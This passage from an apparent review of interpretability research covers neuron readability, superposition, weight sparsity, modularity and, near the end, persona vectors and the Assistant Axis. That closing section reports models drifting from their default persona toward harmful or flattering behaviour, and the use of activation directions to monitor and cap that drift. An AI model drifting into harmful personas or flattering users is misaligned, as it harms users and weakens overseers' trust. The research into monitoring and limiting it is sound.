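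If the model hardly needs weak activations, a neuron that is interpretable only when strongly active may still be interpretable whenever the model relies on it. The result does not show that strong activations are interpretable, which Tigges and colleagues tested separately.

Tigges and colleagues traced what drives each neuron and what later neurons do with its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Given only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron responds from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is easy, because random text is seldom about the neuron's topic and even a vague description would be enough. In a harder test, the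 researchers removed a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that the simulation could have repaired. The simulation covered only strong activations, and the researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that networks are readable. That is a reason to want outside tests, and some already exist.

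### Reading what a neuron writes

Most descriptions of neurons cover what makes them respond. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic fellows programme, 23 November 2026) instead examines what neurons contribute to the output. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. It can respond to many things, but its contribution always points in the same direction, or in the opposite direction when the activation is negative.

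Shone and Dunlap put the vector into words using the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. An older method, the logit lens, treats a vector from any layer as if it were already at the end of the network and reads off the tokens it would favour there. This often fails in earlier layers because later layers still transform the vector.

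The J-lens estimates that transformation. Researchers calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream at one layer and position would change the final residual stream at that position and every later one, a calculation that *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes step by step. The results form a table of numbers called a Jacobian, which the researchers average over many positions and texts. They then multiply a vector by the average table and translate the result into tokens in the usual way. Suppose the first number in the final stream raises the score for "John" and the second raises the score for "Mary". If a neuron in an early layer writes (0, 1), the logit lens would translate it as "Mary". But if later layers typically turn a change of 1 in the second number into a change of 2 in the first, the J-lens would produce (2, 0), which translates to "John".

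One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes "John" to the output both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the fourth Gospel's author. A list of the neuron's triggers looks polysemantic, and an automatic description based on them did not mention the name. Across their samples, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer. They also found that, across most layers, a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to another layer, and that facts depend on many neurons, most of them related to the fact.

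Readouts from the J-lens can mislead because they are averages. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains that they describe what an activation tends to make a model say across contexts, not what it does in a particular context. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add a lot of noise to the average, and have built a version that mostly leaves them out. The lens also describes everything in terms of tokens, so it would poorly describe neurons that adjust how confident the model is rather than favouring particular words. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) notes the existence of such neurons in its survey of earlier work.

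The method also assumes that doubling a vector doubles its effect. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that made a language model do four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was added to the activations. No linear readout could have predicted all four. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each produced one task alone but produced an unrelated third task together. Hewitt searched for vectors that behaved this way, so ordinary neurons may behave more regularly. But the result counts against learned features as much as neurons, since both rely on directions with a fixed meaning.

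Practical tests give neurons some support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what triggers them and what they output, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as trained methods.

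### Neurons inside the learned dictionaries

Neurons and learned features overlap more than the debate suggests. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input. In an October study, Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, looking for features whose encoder and decoder both closely matched a single neuron. These "neuron features" accounted for about half of all feature activity in late layers but little in early ones.

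Neuron features also account for much of the agreement between seeds. In a dictionary of 32,000 features for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, about 9,800 reappeared with another seed, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. So most of the recurring features were neurons that the transcoder had rediscovered. Shabalin and Piotrowski's own counts for larger dictionaries don't support their claim that only neuron features recur. With a million features, 22,000 reappeared, and fewer than half of those (10,500) were neuron features.

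The comparison favours learned features in some cases. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when the examples came from their strongest activations, but clearly harder when the examples came from the whole activation range. Transcoders were also much better at detecting specific two-word phrases. The best learned feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 75.6 per cent of the time, and the best neuron almost never did. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1 per cent. A concept may matter to the model even if it is too fine-grained to have its own neuron.

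On the other hand, a transcoder's better copy of the activations may include detail that the model doesn't use. The researchers kept only the MLP block's strongest neurons and added a simple trained correction. This reproduced the block's output less accurately than a transcoder did, but it kept the model's predictions closer to the original ones.

Neurons are stable units for people studying the same network, but few of them have close counterparts in another network, even when they are easy to interpret.

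### How many neurons a model needs

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token when the rise in loss was fixed at 2.9 per cent. In all four families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about twentyfold.

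| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

This shows that a full account of how a large model predicts a single token could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, though it does not show that any one of them is hard to interpret. Part of the rise may come from the test, because larger models have a lower loss, which makes 2.9 per cent of it a stricter limit.

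The post also questions Goodfire's figure. Tigges and colleagues left one shared expert, which handles every token, untouched. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent, or 12 per cent if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens by similarity, without the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. The post leaves the same check on Goodfire's model for later and warns that the result may not hold there, because routing in that model depends much less on what the token is.

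This was its little-known authors' first post on the forum LessWrong, and they asked Goodfire to point out mistakes. The arithmetic is simple enough for others to repeat, and the results for ordinary models are consistent across four families, but so far only one group has made the measurements. The authors plan to test the 90 per cent estimate, which their sparsity results do not address.

### What counts as one job

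The estimates from Cammarata and from Shone and Dunlap are hard to compare because they count different things. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria that researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning: whether it responds to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays one causal role, or resists being split into smaller parts. A unit can meet some of these criteria and fail others. The "John" neuron responds to both a hacking tool and a Gospel, which have little in common, so it fails the first criterion, but it plays one causal role. By the standards of 2023, which were mainly about inputs, this neuron would have been evidence against treating neurons as the stable units.

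Some of the change since 2023 therefore comes from asking a different question, which may be an improvement. A neuron affects later layers only through its output, so its causal role seems the better criterion for explaining what the model produces. But a neuron that also activates on the Gospels is a poor choice for an alarm meant to go off when a model's computation involves hacking.

The choice of test texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replied to Goodfire that an explanation should work in unfamiliar situations, because that is where models cause unexpected trouble. The reply suggests testing with gibberish, malicious prompts and random patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A neuron that represents Colorado in ordinary prose might do something else on these inputs.

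### Superposition in the residual stream

Even if neurons were readable, the network could still have superposition elsewhere. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that in a well-trained model close to full capacity, something like it occurs in the residual stream but not among the neurons. One reason is that it is more necessary in the stream. Suppose a model has 30 layers of 10,000 neurons each and a residual stream of 4,000 numbers. Each layer has its own neurons, but all 300,000 have to write to the same 4,000 numbers, so their outputs must overlap. Another reason is that if features overlapped in the neurons as well, they would interfere with one another everywhere, and Linsefors doubts that correcting the errors would be worthwhile.

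If this is right, neurons may be the better units inside MLP blocks, while learned features may still be necessary for the residual stream. Not everyone accepts the claim about neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) still starts from the premise that neurons are polysemantic.

Even with perfect units, a problem remains. Suppose one component writes to a model's residual stream in the direction (1, 0) and a later one reads in the direction (0.8, 0.6). The connection between them has a strength of 0.8, whether or not their functions are related. If they are never active on the same text, that connection is a side effect of many components sharing the stream. A researcher could therefore understand every neuron and still misread the circuit from the weights.

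### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for units in the weights instead of the activations. It rewrites a layer's weights as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction, and it searches for pieces such that only a few are necessary on any given input. Take a layer that turns (x, y) into (2x + y, x + 2y). It is the sum of two pieces:

1.5(x + y) · (1, 1) and 0.5(x − y) · (1, −1).

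The second piece gives zero on the input (3, 3), and the first gives zero on (3, −3). If the layer only receives inputs of these two kinds, the pieces describe its behaviour more simply than its two output neurons do, because both neurons are involved for every input.

VPD, a version of this method from Goodfire, found fewer working pieces in a model's MLP blocks than there were neurons. Linsefors uses this as further evidence against the idea that each neuron stores parts of many unrelated mechanisms, since one would then expect more pieces than neurons. The inference depends on VPD finding all the mechanisms, and the search could merge or miss rare ones. VPD also learns its pieces by training, as a sparse autoencoder does, so researchers need to run it from several seeds before treating the pieces as parts of the network.

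## When interpretable units can be expected to form

Some networks may have readable neurons, others may have readable features that only a second network can extract, and others may have neither. The outcome could depend on the task, the network's size, the limits its designers set and how training reached the final weights. Researchers can test each factor by changing it and keeping the others the same.

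### Tasks with separable parts

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon argued that complex systems tend to be "nearly decomposable", meaning that they consist of parts with strong interactions inside them and weak ones between them. One of his examples was heat in a building. The air within a room soon reaches an even temperature, while differences between well-insulated rooms take much longer to fade. An observer can therefore predict a room's temperature over a few minutes while ignoring the other rooms. Over a day the other rooms matter, but only through their average temperatures. Researchers make a similar assumption when they describe a circuit without the rest of the network.

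Simon used a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, to explain why such systems are common. Their watches have 1,000 parts each, and when the telephone interrupts either of them, the unfinished assembly falls to pieces. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora first makes 100 stable units of ten parts each, then joins these into 10 larger units, and finally joins those into a watch, which takes 111 small assemblies in total.

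Suppose that the chance of an interruption is 1 per cent at every step. Hora completes 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, of the assemblies he starts. Tempus completes 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000. The average number of steps needed to finish an assembly of n pieces, including the lost work, is

(0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) / 0.01.

This comes to 10.6 steps for each of Hora's assemblies, and so about 1,170 for a watch. Tempus needs about 2.3 million, or 2,000 times as many. (Simon's rougher calculation gave a factor of 4,000.)

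The story applies to things that grow in stages and can lose their progress. Simon thought evolution worked this way. The story applies less well to gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, which adjusts all the weights together and never has to start again from separate parts.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found another possible origin for modules in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005). They simulated the evolution of small circuits of logic gates. One goal was to compute (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w). When this goal stayed fixed, the evolved circuits worked but had tangled wiring. In other runs, the researchers switched every 20 generations between this goal and (x XOR y) OR (z XOR w), which combines the same two XORs with OR instead of AND. These circuits evolved a module for each XOR and a third module for the last step, so they could adapt to each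 switch with a few changes. Simple neural networks evolved in the same way. Modules did not evolve when successive goals had no sub-goals in common.

Language models also have to combine the same skills in many ways. But they are trained on all the combinations together, and their training objective, predicting the next token, never changes, so Kashtan and Alon's result may not apply to them. The tiny networks had fewer possible explanations when they learned several logic gates at once, which is weak evidence that it does apply.

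### Costly connections

Modules can also evolve under a fixed goal if selection penalises connections. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson evolved networks to detect whether both the left and the right half of an eight-pixel input contained certain patterns. When selection favoured only performance, the networks became tangled and never split into a left part and a right part. When selection also favoured less wiring, the networks became much more modular, and they split this way in more than half of the runs.

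The task had two halves that a network could handle separately until the last step, so connections between them increased the penalty without improving the answer. A penalty on connections should reduce their number in any network, but it can only reveal sub-tasks if the task contains them.

In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) describe Liu and colleagues' version for gradient descent, which gives each neuron a position and penalises connections during training. The networks became more modular and easier to interpret with only a slight loss of performance, but the tasks were small.

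Seet and colleagues propose using hardware to discourage dense connections. Graphics chips exchange huge amounts of data quickly, which makes densely connected networks practical. On hardware with slower, narrower links, designers would have to keep most of the computation local and make each node more powerful to compensate. They argue by analogy with decision trees and other simple models, which keep most features separate and compete well with neural networks on small tables of data. It is not clear that local computation would be interpretable. Their main example of a system with slow links and powerful nodes is the brain, which they accept would be hard to call interpretable. Making the nodes more powerful may only move the complexity from the connections into the nodes.

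### Room for features

In 2022, Anthropic researchers built a toy model to find out when networks use superposition. The networks that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained had to squeeze a list of features, x, into a shorter list of hidden numbers and then recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The weights W compress the list, the same weights in reverse (Wᵀ) expand it, and b is a constant for each feature. Training reduces the loss

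L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

which adds up the squared errors over all inputs x and features i, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ.

With five features and two hidden numbers, how many features the network stored and how it arranged them depended on how often they were present. When they were always present, the network gave the two most important features directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

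We can see why in an example with two features and a single hidden neuron. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and has a value between 0 and 1 when present. The second feature is half as important as the first.

One option is to dedicate the neuron to the first feature, with W = (1, 0). The network then recovers that feature perfectly and can only guess the average value, p/2, for the second. Its loss is

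½ (p/3 − p²/4).

The other option is to share the neuron, with W = (1, −1), so that it holds x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is present, the neuron is positive, and the ReLU removes the negative value that would otherwise appear in the second output. If only the second is present, the reverse happens. Both cases are free of error. But if the features are 0.7 and 0.4, the neuron holds 0.3, and the network returns 0.3 and 0. Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, 0.4. The average square of the smaller value is 1/6, and both features are present with probability p², so the loss is

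(1 + ½) · p²/6 = p²/4.

| Chance that each feature is present | Loss with a dedicated neuron | Loss with a shared neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.015 | 0.0025 |
| 44 per cent | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| 90 per cent | 0.049 | 0.20 |

Ignoring a rare feature adds a loss roughly proportional to p, the probability that the feature occurs. Sharing causes errors only when both features occur together, so it adds a loss proportional to p². Sharing is therefore better only when features are rare enough. Adjusting the weights and constants would change how rare they must be, but very rare features would still share and very common ones would not.

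The hidden layer of this toy model has no activation function, such as a ReLU, acting on each number separately. Elhage and colleagues argue that such a function encourages features to line up with neurons, though features don't always do so. Without one, the hidden layer is more like a transformer's residual stream than its MLP neurons, and Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream. But Elhage and colleagues also showed that a small network can compute with features in superposition, for example to find absolute values.

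Later work has changed the picture for larger numbers of features. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the toy model on 10,000 equally important features, of which about 50 were present at a time. Narrow networks stored some features and dropped the rest completely, even though all the features were alike. Wider networks stored more, until at a critical width every feature had a direction. This width grows roughly in proportion to

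E · log(n/E),

where n is the number of features and E is the average number present. Here the expression is about 265, so a few hundred hidden numbers should be able to hold all 10,000 features. At every width they tested, the network stored more features than it had hidden numbers.

When some features were more frequent than others, the frequent ones took up more of the space. Packing rare features together adds the least error, but a narrow network was also more likely to drop them. If researchers can't find a rare concept in a model, the model may never have stored it.

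### Crowding in a language model

It is harder to tell whether a lack of room explains polysemantic neurons in language models. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small models on simple children's stories. Each layer of their main model has 8,192 MLP neurons, but only the eight most active can pass on a signal. They then trained a layer of 1,024 ordinary neurons to imitate one of these layers. Most of the activity associated with each original neuron was spread over about 20 of the new ones, and each new neuron combined about 150 of the originals. One new neuron mixed four unrelated patterns, including body parts after "own" and expressions of time after "upon".

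Compression can therefore produce polysemantic neurons in a language model. But the small layer was copying a layer designed to have very specific neurons, and ordinary training may never have a similar target.

Another of Korznikov and colleagues' results suggests that a shortage of neurons is not the main obstacle to interpretable ones. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 neurons, then used them to judge which passages activated each one. Guessing would be right half the time. The judgements were 56.5 per cent correct for an ordinary model with 256 neurons per layer and 66.7 per cent correct for one with 8,192. When only eight of the 8,192 could be active, they were 86.6 per cent correct. Having 32 times as many neurons helped less than limiting how many could be active at once. Cammarata's retrained versions of InceptionV1 are also evidence against the explanation that there are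 too few neurons.

Limiting activity made the sparse model worse at predicting text, so it did only about as well as an ordinary model with an eighth as many neurons.

### Networks with few connections

Designers can limit the weights instead of the activity. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the others to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. According to *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the main advantage is being certain that the parts have few interactions and that none of these are side effects of a crowded residual stream.

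Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform the task with every other component fixed at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model (one without the limit) that predicted code equally well.

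The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the answer.

A second circuit let the researchers predict mistakes. The model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text to determine whether to close one square bracket or two. A very long list should dilute this average, and the full model did close too few brackets on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests they count brackets in a similar way.

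The limit on weights means the models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. Making a model larger without adding non-zero weights improved both its performance and its interpretability, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. Some components were also polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

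Developers are unlikely to train a leading model this way, so Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The method worked less well in a second example, about colons at the end of a line of code.

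### Checking the sparse circuits

Small circuits may not describe what the whole model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third. But the search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 components were enough for more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

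Drori also used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The search for circuits used only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can solve these either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81 per cent of the time, so it could not have relied on the second method. Many of the circuits did rely on it, and got these sentences wrong. Drori attributes this to the search rather than to sparse training. But the comparison of circuit sizes depends on that search, so the sixteenfold difference is weaker evidence than it first seems.

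Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by testing one weight at a time in the full model. They set a weight to zero, recorded which predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75 per cent of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25 per cent.

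On the strictest test, 15 per cent of the non-zero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models and 9.6 per cent in a sparse model of Drori's had a reliable rule, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense models. In one neuron that responds to numbers, separate weights handled numbers of one, two and three digits. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so the test probably missed some weights with a clear role. These results are better evidence than circuit size that sparse training makes a network more readable, although most non-zero weights remain unexplained.

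### Two networks that draw the same skull

How training reaches a solution may matter as well as the limits on it. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared two routes to the same picture. They used pictures from Picbreeder, a website where a small network generates each picture by taking a pixel's position and returning its colour. Visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set of random variations, and the site then varied those. Others could continue from any published picture. One line of choices led to a skull, although nobody had set out to make one.

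Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a network of the same design to draw that skull. The two pictures look almost identical, but the networks differ inside. In the evolved network, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes an eye wink. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorts the picture with no clear meaning. The evolved network also uses the skull's symmetry, while the trained one builds much of the left and right sides separately. Kumar and colleagues found similar results with pictures of a butterfly and an apple. They call the trained network's organisation "fractured" because it stores one regularity in several unconnected pieces, and "entangled" because it mixes things that should be independent.

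This is a clear case of identical behaviour with different internal organisation, and it supports the second position. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem. The main objection is that each network had to draw only one picture, so it lost nothing by treating the two sides of a skull separately. A network that handles millions of pictures might do better by learning symmetry once. InceptionV1 learned from over a million photographs by gradient descent, and its curve detectors form an orderly family.

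The two groups of networks also differ in more than how they were produced. Picbreeder's networks start very small and gain connections gradually, so they have far fewer connections than the trained ones, which could explain part of the difference in internal organisation. Visitors may also have preferred pictures whose variations looked meaningful, which would favour networks where one weight controls one feature of the picture. Researchers could separate these explanations by training equally sparse networks with gradient descent on many related pictures.

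### Flat directions and modules

Even without special constraints, gradient descent may favour modules, because more settings of the weights give a modular solution than a non-modular one. Each setting is a point in a landscape whose height is the loss. Moving in a flat direction changes the weights but not the loss, as can happen when a ReLU neuron's weights are rescaled.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure flatness with a quantity from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many settings compute the same thing. Let V(ε) be the volume of all settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. The learning coefficient, λ, describes how quickly this volume shrinks as ε approaches zero:

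λ = lim ε · d(log V(ε)) / dε.

If there is one weight w and the loss is w², the acceptable values lie between −√ε and √ε, and λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near its minimum, and λ is ¼. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the range of acceptable values 100-fold for w² but only tenfold for w⁴. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. In the simplest case, a network with N weights and F flat directions has λ = (N − F)/2, so 2λ is the number of weights that affect the loss.

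Bushnaq and colleagues adapt this measure to trained networks. They replace the usual loss with the difference from the trained network's outputs, so that two networks with equal scores but different answers don't count as the same. They also keep ε above zero to ignore differences small enough to be noise.

They then offer a heuristic argument, not a proof, that modular networks have more flat directions. The tank fed by two pipes gives a simplified illustration. Its loss, (a + b − 10)², leaves one direction free. Now suppose that another part of the system draws on the second pipe alone and needs a flow of 7. The loss becomes

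(a + b − 10)² + (b − 7)²,

and no free direction remains. A connection that depends on the inner workings of another part removes freedom, while one that uses only its total does not. Simon's rooms, which affect one another only through their average temperatures, are like the second kind.

According to singular learning theory, learning favours flatter regions of the loss landscape because they contain more low-loss parameter settings. But the theory describes an idealised learner with unlimited data, and Bushnaq and colleagues say it must be extended before it applies to real networks. Flatness also doesn't guarantee modules, because it arises when a layer's activations duplicate one another or when several ReLUs switch on for the same inputs.

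Ordinary networks show some modularity. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, divided networks into groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Trained networks usually split more cleanly than networks with random starting weights, and often more cleanly than copies with shuffled weights. Many of the groups mattered to performance and responded to related features, but others did not. One would expect these results if training favours modules, whether or not flat directions are the reason.

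### Many rules and no single algorithm

A network can have interpretable units without having a simple algorithm. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, gives an example from four language models doing short sums. A small share of the MLP neurons, about 1.5 per cent in each of the later layers of one model, accounted for most of the models' performance on these sums. Most of these neurons followed a simple rule, such as raising the scores of certain answers when the result fell in a particular range or when one of the numbers ended in a particular digit.

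A model can add two numbers by combining simple rules, none of which gives the answer alone. Suppose that for 36 + 59, one neuron adds 2 to the score of every answer from 90 to 99, and another adds 2 to every answer that ends in 5. Only 95 fits both rules and receives 4. Researchers called this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". Removing the neurons whose rules applied to a particular sum did more harm than removing the same number of other important neurons, so the rules help explain how the model reached its answers. Saved copies from one model's training showed that the same kind of mechanism was already present early on and remained the main one.

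It is not surprising that a language model learns partial rules for arithmetic instead of a general method. Arithmetic makes up a small part of its training text, most of the numbers are short, and each partial rule improves some predictions by itself. A general method for carrying digits may add little until long sums are common. By contrast, small transformers trained only on modular addition develop an orderly internal structure that represents numbers as points on circles.

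Later studies found more organisation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two pathways look like a few well-coordinated groups of rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix account covers two of the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, so those two models have been described both as a collection of rules and as something close to an algorithm. The two descriptions may be compatible, because a neuron that responds to every tenth number both follows a rule about last digits and detects a position on a circle. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones may add numbers differently.

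The result partly supports the first position. Researchers could interpret most of the important neurons, but a full explanation of the behaviour is a long list of rules that no one could have guessed from knowing only that the model adds correctly.

### The conditions compared

| Condition | What it predicts | Evidence for | Evidence against, or gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals change but share sub-goals | A module for each sub-goal | Kashtan and Alon's evolved circuits | Language models have one fixed goal and learn by gradient descent |
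| Connections have a cost | Few links between parts that can work separately | Clune and colleagues' evolved networks; small networks trained with a penalty | No large-scale test; powerful nodes may still be unreadable |
| The network has enough room for its features | Less superposition | The toy model; Korznikov and colleagues' compressed layer | 32 times as many neurons made a language model only slightly more readable |
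| Few neurons can be active at once | More specific neurons | 86.6 per cent correct judgements, against 66.7 per cent without the limit | Tested on small models of children's stories; needs more neurons for the same performance |
| Most weights are zero | Small circuits and readable weights | Gao and colleagues' circuits; Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test of single weights | Drori's misleading circuits; very high computing cost; most non-zero weights unexplained |
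| Open-ended selection finds the network | Weights that control meaningful parts of the output | Kumar and colleagues' skull, butterfly and apple | One picture per network; sparse wiring may explain part of the difference |
| Training favours flat regions | Some modularity without special limits | Filan's groups of neurons | The link from flatness to modules is heuristic; some groups have no clear role |
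| Many partial rules each improve predictions | Readable neurons but no single algorithm | Nikankin and colleagues' arithmetic neurons | The helix account suggests a simpler description of some of the same models |

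## Do consistent character traits have a consistent internal basis?

Addition and copying are narrow tasks, but users of language models also notice broader regularities. One model is always polite, another flatters its users, and a third readily admits when it is unsure. We explain such regularities in people by their character, and we could do the same with models. A trait might correspond to one thing inside the network that is active whenever the trait shows, or it might be a convenient name for many separate habits that training produced together.

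### Computing a direction for a trait

In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors, which are directions in activation space for character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to compute one. An automated procedure starts from a description of the trait in ordinary language and collects the model's activations on two groups of responses, one with the trait and one without. The persona vector is the difference between the averages:

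v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it).

If the average activation is (5, 2) when the model flatters and (1, 2) when it does not, the difference v is (4, 0). Researchers can then steer the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations while it writes, using a positive multiple to strengthen the trait or a negative one to suppress it. They can also monitor the trait by measuring how far the activations lie along v. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, cite the Anthropic work as evidence that training can change a model's character by shifting it along such directions, often in unexpected ways.

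The evidence that a persona vector reflects a trait inside the model comes from what happens when researchers add the vector to the model's activations or subtract it. The vector's existence is no evidence of a trait, because the model's average activations differ between any two groups of texts.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues looked for the internal basis of the helpful manner that chatbots adopt by default. They asked three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 characters, such as a lawyer, a pirate and a ghost. Each model answered 240 questions as each character, under five instructions. After discarding out-of-character responses, the researchers averaged the activations for each character and looked for the directions along which these averages varied most.

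The main direction had bards and ghosts towards one end and reviewers and consultants towards the other, with the default manner very close to the consultants' end. The characters' positions along this direction were nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 (1 would be perfect agreement). The second direction was similar in Qwen and Llama but less so in Gemma, and Gemma's third direction had almost nothing in common with the other two models'. The models therefore shared one broad distinction between characters but fewer of the finer ones.

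The researchers computed the Assistant Axis by subtracting the average activation for all fully played characters from the average activation for the default persona. Steering models away from the default made them more likely to adopt another identity. When the researchers told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it named the Chinese company that developed it. After steering, it said it was born in São Paulo.

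The axis seems to exist before the training that turns a model into an assistant. Lu and colleagues steered two base models, which had only learned to predict text, towards the assistant end of the axis. The models then more often completed "My job is to" with the work of therapists, consultants and similar professions. The assistant's manner may therefore come partly from helpful people in the pretraining text.

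But models move along the axis during conversations. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations in each of four areas, with other language models playing the users. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next response lay on the axis, but for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous response. So a model's character may seem steady over thousands of coding conversations largely because the requests are similar.

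The further a model had drifted from the assistant end of the axis, the more often it gave a harmful answer to the next question, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The character it adopted also mattered. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis does not capture this difference because it measures only how far a model has moved from its default character.

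Lu and colleagues used the axis to limit drift. At each chosen layer, they replaced the activations h with

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v is (1, 0) and τ is 2, the activations (−1, 3) become (2, 3), while (4, 3) stay as they are. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful responses to requests to play harmful characters by nearly 60 per cent, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. That is good evidence that the direction affects behaviour, although about 40 per cent of the harmful responses remained.

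### Misaligned personas

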